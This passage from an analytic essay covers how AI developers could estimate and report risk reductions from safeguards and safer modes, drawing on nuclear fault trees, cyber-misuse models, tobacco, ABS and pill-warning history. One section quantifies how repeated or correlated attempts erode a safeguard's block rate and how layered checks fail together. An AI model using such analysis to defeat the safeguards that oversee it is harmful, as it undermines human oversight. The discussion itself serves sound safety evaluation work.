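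Over ten such questions, the truth should fall outside an expert's limits about once. Suppose it falls outside Ana's limits twice, once on each side, and the other eight answers are split evenly around her middle estimates. A calibrated expert would do at least that badly about 83% of the time, so her score is 0.83. For Ben, the truth falls outside the limits six times, three on each side. A calibrated expert would do at least that badly only about 0.2% of the time. If their ranges are equally narrow, Ana's opinion on the real questions gets more than 400 times the weight of Ben's, and many organisers would drop Ben's altogether. The method also rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't earn a high weight by giving limits too wide to be wrong.

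Weighting experts in this way has usually been more accurate than a simple average in tests that hold back some of the known answers, though researchers dispute by how much. It works only if the test questions resemble the real ones. The vaping panel could have been asked to predict toxin levels in trials that were about to publish results, but an expert who predicts those well may still know little about how forty years of vaping affects the heart.

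AI developers have plenty of questions they could use to test experts' judgement. Before its tester study, Anthropic could have asked a panel what share of the planted dangerous commands people would block. People blocked 13.6%, so an expert who had guessed 50% to 90% should then get less weight in estimates of harms that nobody has measured.

Any such estimate also needs an expiry date. The government asked Public Health England (PHE) to update its review every year until 2022, according to PHE's *Evidence review of e-cigarettes and heated tobacco products 2018* (2018), and most expert estimates get less follow-up than that. Yet Drug Science, as Nutt's committee is now called, was still presenting the panel's ranking on a page updated in April 2024. The e-cigarettes that the panel had in mind took several years to become outdated. An AI model can be replaced within months, so a developer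 that cites a panel's percentage should name the version the panel assessed. It should stop using the figure when it retires that version, unless the panel reviews the new one and confirms that the figure still holds.

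## Risk models for rare and severe harms

The vaping panel could draw on decades of data about disease among smokers. But some of the harms that most worry AI developers, such as a mass-casualty attack aided by AI, have seldom or never happened, so there are few or no cases to count in either mode. Engineers facing this problem break the disaster into steps that are common enough to study, estimate the chance of each step, and combine the results. American nuclear regulators tried this method in the 1970s, and the dispute that followed shows which of the resulting estimates an AI developer could use.

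### Event trees and fault trees

In the 1960s, estimates of the chance of a reactor accident could differ enormously. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a dispute over the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency. General Electric, which built reactors, put it below one in 400 trillion. Other experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000, at least 40 billion times higher. An adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, accused the company of using "fake probabilities".

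In 1972 the Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to produce something better. The project took three years and involved about 60 people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had succeeded the Commission as regulator, published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. The study relies on two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could follow, branching at each safety system according to whether it works. Suppose a cooling pipe in a nuclear plant bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and the building fails to contain the radioactivity 1 time in 10. The chance of a release by this route is one in a million per year.

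A fault tree can estimate the probability of a failure that people may never have seen, such as the failure of an emergency cooling system. It starts from that failure and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose the cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. Both pumps must fail together, so their probabilities are multiplied. If each fails independently 5% of the time, both fail 0.25% of the time. A power failure would also be enough to stop the cooling, so its probability is roughly added to that figure. If the power supply fails 0.75% of the time, the total is about 1%.

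The tree also shows which fix would help more. A third pump would cut cooling failures by only 24%, because all three pumps would still depend on one power supply. Giving each of the two pumps its own supply would cut them by 67%. If every failure rate were twice as high as assumed, a third pump would cut failures by 36% and separate supplies would cut them by 48%. Separate supplies would still be the better choice, even though both original estimates would be wrong.

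### As unlikely as a meteorite

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared reactor accidents with other hazards in terms that lay readers could follow. It estimated that, with 100 reactors running, a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion, against 1 in 4,000 for a car crash. Other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. A reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that did so.

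These comparisons counted only people who died soon after the accident. According to the summary, an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance at a given reactor would cause fewer than ten early deaths but 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. Similar long-term figures didn't exist for other hazards, according to a footnote. That is a fair reason to leave cancers out of a chart, but a reader who saw only "10,000 times" wouldn't know about them.

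After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included critics and defenders of the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method. The group couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had greatly understated how uncertain they were.

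Operating experience could do little to narrow that uncertainty. Large commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which by the rule of three puts the rate below about 1% a year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, so it depended almost entirely on the trees. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted the method could ever give high confidence in a rate so far below what experience had shown.

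The reviewers' best-known objection concerned failures with a common cause. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance, its probability is 1 in a million. But if a single event disables all three systems 1 time in 1,000, the probability is at least 1,000 times higher. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had knocked out several systems meant to back each other up. WASH-1400 didn't identify fire as an important cause of accidents.

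Some of the study's calculations made matters worse. For a common-cause failure of the emergency shutdown, the team took the geometric mean of an upper and a lower bound that were a million times apart. The result is 1,000 times below the upper bound, and there is no evidence that the true value lies near the middle.

Lewis and colleagues called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". In a policy statement sent to Congress in January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979).

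The summary had allowed for its accident probabilities being off by up to a factor of five in either direction. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400*, argued for a factor of 20, although they also thought that the central estimates of early deaths might be too high. With a factor of 20, "10,000 times" could mean anything from 500 to 200,000 times. Reactors would still look much safer than the other hazards, so the summary's general message could have been right even though its number was unreliable.

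### What survived

In its new instructions, the NRC still allowed staff to use the method to compare alternative designs if they took the criticisms into account, but told them not to base a regulatory decision mainly on WASH-1400's probabilities. According to Wellock, engineers had mostly used fault trees to compare designs before 1975.

Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If the chance was one in 20,000 per reactor per year, the probability of a melt so early in the industry's history was only about 2%. The accident was therefore evidence that the estimate was too low, though one accident can't prove it. But WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident. An NRC history, also called *The Reactor Safety Study*, credits the accident with reviving the method,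 and by 1982 the agency's chairman considered the method important for licensing, new designs and choosing what to inspect.

The method, called probabilistic risk assessment, has since become standard practice. When the NRC updated the study in 1989, it also commissioned a peer review, which Lewis's group had found badly lacking the first time. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), the method is central to a new optional route for licensing reactors that took effect in April 2026.

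### Models of AI misuse

Researchers have begun to build similar models for AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur crime to state espionage. They:

1. chose the scenarios by type of attacker, target and attack;
2. divided each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success;
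3. estimated those four factors for a world without useful AI, from crime data and expert review;
4. chose two sets of hacking problems to stand for an AI system's ability;
5. asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve problems of a given difficulty;
6. drew random values from the resulting ranges many times over, and multiplied them to get a spread of possible yearly losses.

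In a model like this, small changes multiply into large ones. If AI brings in 20% more attackers, who each make 50% more attempts, succeed 50% more often and do 10% more damage per success, losses almost triple. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16.

Nine of the 43 security experts the researchers approached agreed to take part, and they estimated only one scenario, an attack on small companies. Even that required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a best guess, lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence level. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts. In the scenario that both estimated, Claude's estimates of the chances of success differed from the experts' by 6% on average. But its estimates of quantities,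 such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower, and the two estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

The best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to Claude giving narrower ranges than the baseline had. For example, suppose the baseline allows a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $50 million, which averages $5.9 million. If an estimator leaves out the extreme case, the average falls to $1 million, an apparent reduction of 83% although nothing has become safer. A developer that uses a wide range for its old mode and a narrow one for its new mode could make the same mistake.

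Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by using a modified model that anyone can download, so their models don't compare deployment modes. To compare two modes, a developer would have to add safeguards to the models and estimate how each one changes the four factors.

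An advantage of relative risk is that the developer doesn't need to know the number of attackers, which cancels out if it is the same in both modes. If a safeguard halves the chance that an attempt succeeds and changes nothing else, expected losses halve whether there are ten attackers or ten thousand.

A risk reduction measured on one product can overstate the reduction in total harm when attackers can use other tools. Suppose 40% of the expected harm comes through the developer's product and 60% through other tools. A safeguard that prevents 90% of the harm done with the product would cut the total by 36%. If attackers switch to other tools and cause half of that harm anyway, the total falls by only 18%, though the developer could still truthfully claim a 90% reduction for its own product.

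Cybercrime is easier to model than a mass-casualty attack because developers can estimate a baseline from many past crimes. WASH-1400 left out sabotage, and Lewis and colleagues thought this was right because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. A model of deliberate mass killing needs the same kind of estimate. If the model covers only the steps after someone has decided to attack, the developer should present its result as a reduction in an attacker's chance of success.

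### Trials with novices

Controlled studies can replace some of the guesses in these models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet or leading AI models. They had eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks on their own. Four of the 77 people in the AI group and five of the 76 in the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks.

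Too few people succeeded to estimate the size of any effect with much precision. The relative risk is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 2.8, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by 78% or almost tripling it. A developer couldn't use this trial to claim that its models give no help.

The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate at answering questions and writing code as novices without it. The gap between the two studies is another reason for caution about proxy outcomes, since a person who can answer a question about a procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

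Both studies measure how much AI adds to what people could do without it, and the laboratory trial ran with the models' safety classifiers off. The results can therefore set an upper limit on how much a safeguard reduces risk. If unrestricted AI makes a novice four times as likely to succeed, a perfect safeguard would cut the chance of success by 75%, back to its level without AI. If AI raises the chance by 40%, a perfect safeguard would cut it by 29%. To measure the reduction from a real safeguard, researchers would need another group that uses the same model with the safeguard on.

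Trials would need harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, because nobody can ethically run the real experiment. Volunteers who follow the rules for eight weeks may differ from someone who has a year, some money and a strong motive. The AI models in these trials are also out of date, so a small effect measured in 2025 is poor evidence of a small effect now.

### Ten attempts at one safeguard

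The block rate, the share of dangerous requests that a safeguard stops, is the figure a developer is most likely to have. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and every attempt would succeed without the safeguard. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance of at least one success is 65%. The table shows how the safeguard's benefit shrinks as someone keeps trying.

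| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, 90% blocked | Reduction | Chance of at least one success, 99% blocked | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 1% | 99% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 10% | 90% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 18% | 82% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 39% | 61% |

How much a safeguard that stops 90% of attempts reduces harm depends on the type of harm. If every success does separate damage, as when an agent deletes files, ten attempts lead to one loss on average instead of ten, a 90% reduction in harm. If one success gives an attacker everything they need, ten attempts still have a 65% chance of causing the harm, so the reduction is only 35%. Closing the account after three blocked requests lowers that chance to 27%, provided that the person can't open another account.

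The reduction is also larger if attempts would often fail anyway. Suppose 1 attempt in 10 succeeds without the safeguard and 1 in 100 succeeds with it. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from 65% to just under 10%, an 85% reduction.

In practice, one person's attempts are rarely independent. A safeguard might block every attempt by nine people in ten and none by the tenth. Its block rate is still 90%, but a randomly chosen person's chance of success stays at 10% however often they try. If half of the people get through 18% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, a randomly chosen person's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 52%. Correlation between a person's attempts therefore makes the safeguard look better than the table suggests.

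The worst case is much more likely when people's chances of success are correlated. Suppose 1,000 people each try once to beat a safeguard, and each has a 10% chance. If their chances are independent, about 100 succeed. If they all use the same method, and it has a 10% chance of working, there is a 90% chance that nobody succeeds and a 10% chance that everybody does. The average number of successes is 100 in both cases, but a developer worried about catastrophe should care far more about the second.

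Layered safeguards can fail together, a problem Lewis and colleagues found in reactors. Two independent checks that each block 90% of attempts together let through 1%. If both checks use similar models and miss the same requests, they let through 10%, and the second check adds nothing. A developer should run the same attempts through both checks and count how many get past both before multiplying the two miss rates.

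### Whether to publish the number

Murray and colleagues argue for publishing detailed estimates even when they are very uncertain, because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. WASH-1400, for example, stated that radioactivity leaking into a small river would stay well below the legal limit. Reviewers redid the calculation with the study's own numbers and found that the radioactivity would be ten times the limit. They could not have caught this error if the study had only called the risk low.

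The argument against publishing a numerical estimate is that readers will remember the number and forget how uncertain it is. The executive summary was by far the most widely read part of WASH-1400, and people misused its charts even though a note under them gave the uncertainty as a factor of five. Lewis and colleagues recommended that where data are inadequate, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge and not be pressed to quantify what they can't. An AI company has commercial reasons to want a reassuring number, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had political reasons to want one.

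This objection applies more to putting a percentage in a headline than to publishing the model behind it. A developer could release the tree, the range for each input and the assumptions that change the answer most, and share details that might help an attacker only with vetted reviewers. The calculations would have to be easy to follow, since reviewers of WASH-1400 struggled to trace the calculations in that report. For a mass-casualty attack, nobody yet has good enough estimates of the number of attackers, their alternatives or the ways safeguards fail together to support a single percentage. A developer that has measured a 90% block rate should therefore report it as a block rate, not as a 90% reduction in risk.

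## How users' behaviour changes the reduction

A percentage reduction in harm usually refers to a fixed amount of use, such as a session, a mile or an attempt. But people may use a mode more, or take less care with it, because they think it is safer. Total harm then falls by less than the percentage suggests, and it can even rise:

total harm = amount of use × harm per use

Suppose a coding agent causes 10 harms per 1,000 tasks, and a new mode cuts that by 60%, to 4. A company that gave the agent 1,000 tasks a month had 10 harms. If it gives the agent 3,000 tasks a month in the new mode, it has 12, which is 20% more. Use has to grow to 2.5 times its old level to cancel out a 60% reduction, and to 10 times to cancel out a 90% reduction.

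Someone deciding how to do a particular task needs to know the harm per task, which fell by 60%. The developer and anyone the agent might hurt also need to know the total. A rise in the total isn't always bad. If employees would otherwise have done the extra 2,000 tasks by hand, with 2 harms per 1,000 tasks, there would have been 14 harms without the new mode, so 12 is an improvement. The company may also think that three times as much finished work is worth two more harms.

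### Riskier tasks and less attention

People may also give a safer mode more dangerous work. Suppose the old mode caused 1 harm per 1,000 routine tasks and 10 per 1,000 tasks on live databases, and the new mode cuts both rates by 60%, as the developer said it would. If database work grows from 5% of tasks to 20% because users now trust the agent with it, the average falls only from 1.45 harms per 1,000 tasks to 1.12. That is a 23% reduction, even though the safeguard still cuts the rate for each kind of task by 60%.

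Users may also stop checking the agent's work. Suppose a user working without a safeguard misses half of the agent's dangerous actions, and the developer adds a check that misses 60% of them. If the user stays just as alert, 30% get past both, a 40% reduction. If the user stops looking, 60% get through, which is 20% more than without the check. With a check that misses only 10%, the number that get through still falls by 80% even if the user stops looking. Modes like Claude Code's auto mode are meant to let people stop approving every action, so some loss of attention is intended.

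### When most people were already safer

Even if users don't change how much they use the agent or what they use it for, the total reduction in harm depends on which mode they used before. In this invented example, everyone switches to a mode with 3 harms per 1,000 sessions.

| | Share of sessions | Harms per 1,000 sessions | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: no safeguard | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
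| Before: careful review | 75% | 1 | 0.75 |
| Before: all sessions | 100% | | 3.25 |
| After: new mode | 100% | 3 | 3 |

Average harm falls by about 8%, but the risk triples in three quarters of sessions. The developer could truthfully advertise 70% less harm than with no safeguard, but most of its users would be worse off if they believed that figure applied to them.

The 8% reduction also depends heavily on the share of unguarded sessions. If that share had been 20% instead of 25%, the old average would have been 2.8, and the same change would have raised harm by 7%. With the original 25%, moving only the unguarded sessions would lower the average to 1.5, a 54% reduction, but it is difficult to find out which users are careful. In Claude Code, where many users skip the permission prompts or click through them, the careful share is probably far below 75%. It might be higher among a hospital's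 programmers.

### Light cigarettes

Smokers of "light" cigarettes undid much of a nicotine reduction that looked large in machine tests. Manufacturers put small ventilation holes in the filter, so when a machine smokes the cigarette, air dilutes the smoke and the machine records less nicotine. But *A review of the evidence on cigarettes with reduced addictiveness potential* explains that the tobacco contains a normal amount of nicotine, and smokers can get more of it by taking larger puffs, blocking the holes or smoking more cigarettes.

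Nakazawa, Shigeta and Ozasa (2004), in *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, measured the nicotine intake of 458 male smokers in Kyoto. They tested the men's urine for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. The table compares smokers of weaker brands with smokers of the strongest brands, whose packets listed an average of 1.1 mg of nicotine.

| | Brands averaging 0.5 mg | Brands with 0.1 mg |
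|---|---|---|
| Reduction implied by the packet | 55% | 91% |
| Measured reduction, all smokers | 24% | 47% |
| Smokers with low dependence | 42% | 68% |
| Smokers with moderate dependence | 19% | 47% |
| Smokers with heavy dependence | 8% | 15% |

Men on the weakest brands smoked about as many cigarettes a day as men on the strongest, so they must have compensated mainly by smoking each one differently. They may have done so unknowingly, since cotinine levels didn't vary with how deeply the men said they inhaled. The men had chosen their own brands, and those on the weakest were closer to quitting, so the brand may not account for all of the 47%.

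The most dependent smokers gained the least. AI developers should check whether the same is true of their heaviest users, who account for a large share of total use and may have the most practice at getting around safeguards.

Other evidence points to partial compensation. *Comparative risk assessment of tobacco smoke constituents* cites an estimate that smokers who switch brands compensate for about two thirds of the difference in labelled yield, which would turn a 60% reduction on the packet into 20%. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* pooled 14 estimates and found that smokers of the highest-tar cigarettes had 1.42 times the lung cancer risk of smokers of the lowest-tar cigarettes (interval 1.18 to 1.71), so the low-tar smokers' risk was about 30% lower. These smokers chose their cigarettes too, so other differences between the groups may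 explain part of the gap.

Smokers adjusted their puffs to get nicotine whether or not they felt safer, so their behaviour wasn't quite risk compensation. AI users can work around a safer mode in much the same way. If it blocks a command they want to run, they can paste the command into a terminal or briefly switch modes.

The belief that light cigarettes were safer could do a different kind of damage, by persuading people to keep smoking when they might have quit. In 2006 the US judge Gladys Kessler found that the tobacco companies had defrauded the public about the hazards of smoking. Kessler found that the industry had known for years that people often smoked more light cigarettes to meet their need for nicotine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette makers lose their appeal of landmark ruling*. A list of the rulings, Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Kessler's Findings*,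 adds that the companies recognised internally that smokers used the claims as an excuse for not quitting. In public they denied that compensation was nearly complete and that the machine test was flawed. ("Nearly complete" fits the heavily dependent men in Kyoto better than the others.)

Kessler ordered the companies to remove "light" and "low tar" from their packets and brand names, according to a Department of Justice filing. In 2009 an appeals court upheld most of the decision, including the finding that the companies had knowingly spread false information about these cigarettes (Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* summarises the case). A developer would come uncomfortably close to doing the same if it kept advertising the test result when its logs showed users taking more risks in its safer mode.

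It is harder to tell how many smokers put off quitting because of light cigarettes. In a national survey, *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound*, smokers of light cigarettes were more likely than other smokers to be planning to quit, but not significantly more likely to have tried. Light cigarettes may have given them a reason to wait, or may have attracted people who already worried about smoking.

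Smokers respond differently when the tobacco itself contains little nicotine. In a six-week randomised trial, people given the cigarettes with the least nicotine smoked about 25–40% fewer a day than people given their usual brand or cigarettes with normal nicotine. Puffing harder doesn't help much because there is little nicotine to extract. Similarly, an agent that has no password for the live database can't delete it, however the user phrases the request. Safeguards that limit what an agent can do are therefore more likely to keep the risk reduction measured in testing than warnings, which a user in a hurry can click past.

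### Anti-lock brakes

Strictly speaking, risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity seem safer. In a lecture to injury researchers, Hedlund described it as "using up" the added safety. The classic test looked at anti-lock brakes (ABS) in Munich taxis. ABS stops the wheels from locking under hard braking so the driver can still steer.

In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl hypothesised that less careful driving would cancel out the benefit of ABS. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without ABS, so cautious drivers couldn't choose the safer car. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986. The cabs with ABS had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, according to a 2006 review by Steunpunt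 Verkeersveiligheid, a Belgian road safety research centre. Drivers with ABS also went faster, cut corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision.

The changes in driving are good evidence that drivers compensated. The accident result can't show whether they offset all or only part of the benefit.

*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* found that taxi drivers in Oslo followed other cars more closely if their taxis had antilock brakes. They left a gap of 2.2 seconds instead of 2.8, which is about 8 metres less at 50 km/h. The study found no link between antilock brakes and speed, possibly because traffic was too dense for drivers to go as fast as they wanted.

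American researchers looked for the same effect in ordinary drivers and didn't find it. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent instrumented cars to 12 commuters for two months, with ABS working for one month and disabled for the other. They found no significant difference in speed, following distance, acceleration or lane changes, but twelve people are too few to rule out a modest effect. An earlier roadside study in Ohio, which matched cars' speeds to their number plates, found that cars with ABS were slightly faster at every site, but not significantly.

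Differences in what drivers knew about ABS may explain much of the disagreement. The 12 commuters thought they were helping to test data-collection equipment, and nobody mentioned ABS when recruiting them. In a national telephone survey, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had ABS. But in a test-track experiment with 80 drivers, those who heard about the benefits of ABS and practised hard braking with it drove faster than the comparison group. Mazzae and colleagues report that the experiment's researchers linked the changes in behaviour more to knowing about ABS than to practising with it.

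If that is right, announcing a safeguard can cause some of the compensation. An AI developer that publishes "60% fewer harmful actions" gives users the same kind of explanation the drivers on the track received. An unannounced improvement might keep more of its benefit, so a trial in which nobody hears about the safeguard may overstate the benefit after launch. This isn't a good reason for secrecy, because people need the information to choose a mode.

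Over the longer run, ABS did prevent crashes. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) compared American vehicles with and without ABS from 1995 to 2007. ABS reduced crashes overall by 6% in cars (90% confidence interval 4% to 8%) and by 8% in light trucks and vans. It had almost no overall effect on fatal crashes. In cars, fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13%, but fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road rose by 9%.

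Risk compensation could explain the increase in run-off-road crashes, but so could drivers misusing the brakes. The increase was about 28% in the early 1990s, when many people didn't know they had to keep the pedal pressed down. Kahane and Dang still had no convincing explanation for the 9% increase. An AI developer that sees a disappointing result in real use should find out whether users became careless or never understood the safeguard, because the remedies differ.

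### Seat belts and helmets

Some of the compensation may hurt other people. After Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983, a study in Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid's review found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. The study drew only cautious conclusions about the cause, and it comes from the review's summary of research in favour of risk compensation, which isn't a balanced sample. An AI developer that counted only harm to its own users would miss such an effect.

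The evidence that cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets is weaker. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study that found helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed and another that found men, but not women, rode faster with them. It also cites a meta-analysis that found helmets reduced injuries, with only limited evidence of any negative effect.

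In Taiwan, motorcyclists without helmets were more likely than helmeted riders to be drunk or unlicensed. *Unhelmeted Riding, Drunk Riding, and Unlicensed Riding among Motorcyclists* treats this as evidence against risk compensation, but the difference mostly shows that careful people wear helmets. Researchers testing for risk compensation would have to check whether the same rider takes more risks with a helmet than without one.

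Users sometimes cancel out a safeguard's benefit, often offset part of it, and sometimes don't react at all. The studies don't agree on a standard allowance for this compensation, so a developer shouldn't subtract one from its percentage risk reduction and has to measure what its own users do.

### Experiments with AI labels

Researchers have begun to test how people react to safety messages about AI, but most of the messages tested have been warnings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI (one that tells users what they want to hear). Participants saw no label, a notice that they were dealing with an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning about the effects of sycophancy.

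The basic notice made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the system's moral judgement by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. A fall of 0.18 means that a typical person who saw the label trusted the AI's moral judgement about as much as someone at the 43rd percentile of the group without one. Trust in its performance fell by 0.11, less than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that mattered. The labels did little to reduce the influence of the AI's advice. A developer that only asks users whether a message changed their trust could therefore misjudge its effect on their behaviour.

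*Safety Nudges* (2026) presents a tool that shows warnings during real chatbot conversations when a response seems overconfident, flattering or manipulative. A field study with 45 users examined their awareness of risks and their behaviour. This is a sensible way to study attention, but 45 people are too few to measure a small change in how often someone acts on bad advice.

Reassuring messages are closer to what developers say when they announce a safer mode, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which AI trust labels increased users' trust and another that found no evidence of an increase. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which examines whether a mathematical guarantee affects trust and investment behaviour, reviews similarly mixed findings. It also describes a proposed "tipping point", below which a label raises trust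 in a system and above which it adds none. If that holds for AI agents, a safety label would raise trust most in the less trustworthy ones, where extra trust is most dangerous.

None of these experiments followed users of a chatbot or coding agent to see whether those told that a mode causes 60% less harm use it more, give it riskier tasks or check its work less than those told nothing. They also don't show whether "60% less" changes behaviour more than "lower risk", or whether the people who start checking less are the ones who used to review carefully.

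A developer could test this with four groups, with the safeguard on for two and off for two. In each pair, one group would be told that the safeguard is on and the other would be told nothing. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the safeguard from the effect of the message. Telling people that a safeguard is on when it is off would be dangerous in real projects, so that group would have to work in a test environment where no command can do damage, and the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards. The other three groups should work in the same environment, so that differences in setting don't affect the comparison.

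### What to measure alongside the percentage

A test on a fixed set of tasks can't detect any of these changes in behaviour. A randomised trial in real use can, but only if the developer counts harm per account as well as per session, since use may grow. A developer that publishes a reduction should publish these measures with it, for each mode:

| What may change | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Amount of use | Tasks per account per month, before and after the switch |
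| Kind of use | Share of tasks that involve live systems, money or private data |
| Human attention | Share of harmless planted "dangerous" commands that users catch |
| Where users came from | Share arriving from each earlier mode, with the rate of harm in that mode |
| Total harm | Harms per account per month, including harm to people who don't use the product |

Clicks and time on a page are poor substitutes for planted commands, because a user can stare at a prompt without reading it. Developers should get users' agreement before planting any commands, and plant them rarely enough that users don't start looking for them.

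Developers should also repeat the measurements after several months. In a Dutch experiment that Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid describes, drivers who normally went without a seat belt drove faster when they had to wear one. In the follow-up study, new belt wearers were still driving faster and were more inclined to follow other cars closely. AI users may watch every action in the first week of a new mode but stop by the tenth week, so the reduction measured at launch could be larger than any measured later.

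## Putting the comparison into words and numbers

Even an accurate figure for a reduction in risk can do harm if the developer words it poorly. In October 1995 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills raised the risk of a blood clot in a vein by 100% compared with older pills. The warning went out in 190,000 letters to doctors, pharmacists and health officials, and newspapers reported it. *Risk Communication*, by Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, gives the rates behind the 100% figure.

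| Situation | Clots per 20,000 women |
|---|---|
| Not taking the pill | About 2 |
| Taking a second-generation pill | 3 |
| Taking a third-generation pill | 6 |
| Pregnant | 12 |

The Committee was comparing one pill with another, but many women stopped taking the pill altogether. An official study reported in The Independent suggested that one in twenty pill users may have stopped because of the warnings. The following year, Britain had about 26,000 more conceptions, and abortions rose by 13,600, or almost 9%, after several years of decline.

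If the rates in the table cover the same length of time, a woman who stopped taking a third-generation pill cut her risk from 6 to 2 in 20,000 if she didn't conceive, and doubled it to 12 in 20,000 if she did. Stopping lowered her average risk only if her chance of conceiving was below 40%. Couples who use no contraception usually have about an 85% chance of conceiving within a year.

The Committee had good reason to issue a warning. An extra 3 clots per 20,000 women adds up to 150 among a million women on third-generation pills. Researchers argued for years about whether the risk had doubled, but *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths* cites studies since 1995 that found a higher risk with these pills. The Guttmacher Institute describes an analysis of British medical records in which pill users had fewer clots than would have been expected if they had not changed pills. Nobody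 can know how many women would have stayed on the pill if the letters had given all four rates. From "100%" alone, women couldn't tell that the extra risk was small or that pregnancy was riskier than either pill.

### Which format people understand

Health researchers have repeatedly tested the main ways of describing a benefit. *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 Cochrane review, covers 35 studies of health professionals and the public. The table shows the differences the review found between formats, in standard deviations. A difference of 0.66 means that a typical person who saw the relative reduction found it about as persuasive as someone at the 75th percentile of those who saw the absolute reduction.

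| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of the benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction over absolute reduction | 0.02 (no clear difference) | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction over number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction over number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 (no clear difference) |

A developer that wants people to switch modes will therefore be tempted to publish only the relative figure. None of the comparisons measured what people went on to do, so the effect may fade before they choose. But a newer review of 101 studies, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), also found strong evidence that relative differences make a treatment seem more effective, and moderate to strong evidence that they affect people's intentions more.

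*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested the formats on a real news story. Readers of the BBC's website learned that eating mushrooms lowered the chance of mild cognitive impairment either by 50% or from 19 in 100 people to 9 in 100. The researchers analysed answers from 1,093 readers. Those who saw only the 50% figure and had to estimate the two rates were typically off by 11 percentage points for the higher rate and 6 for the lower. Those who saw the rates and had to recall them typically got both exactly right.

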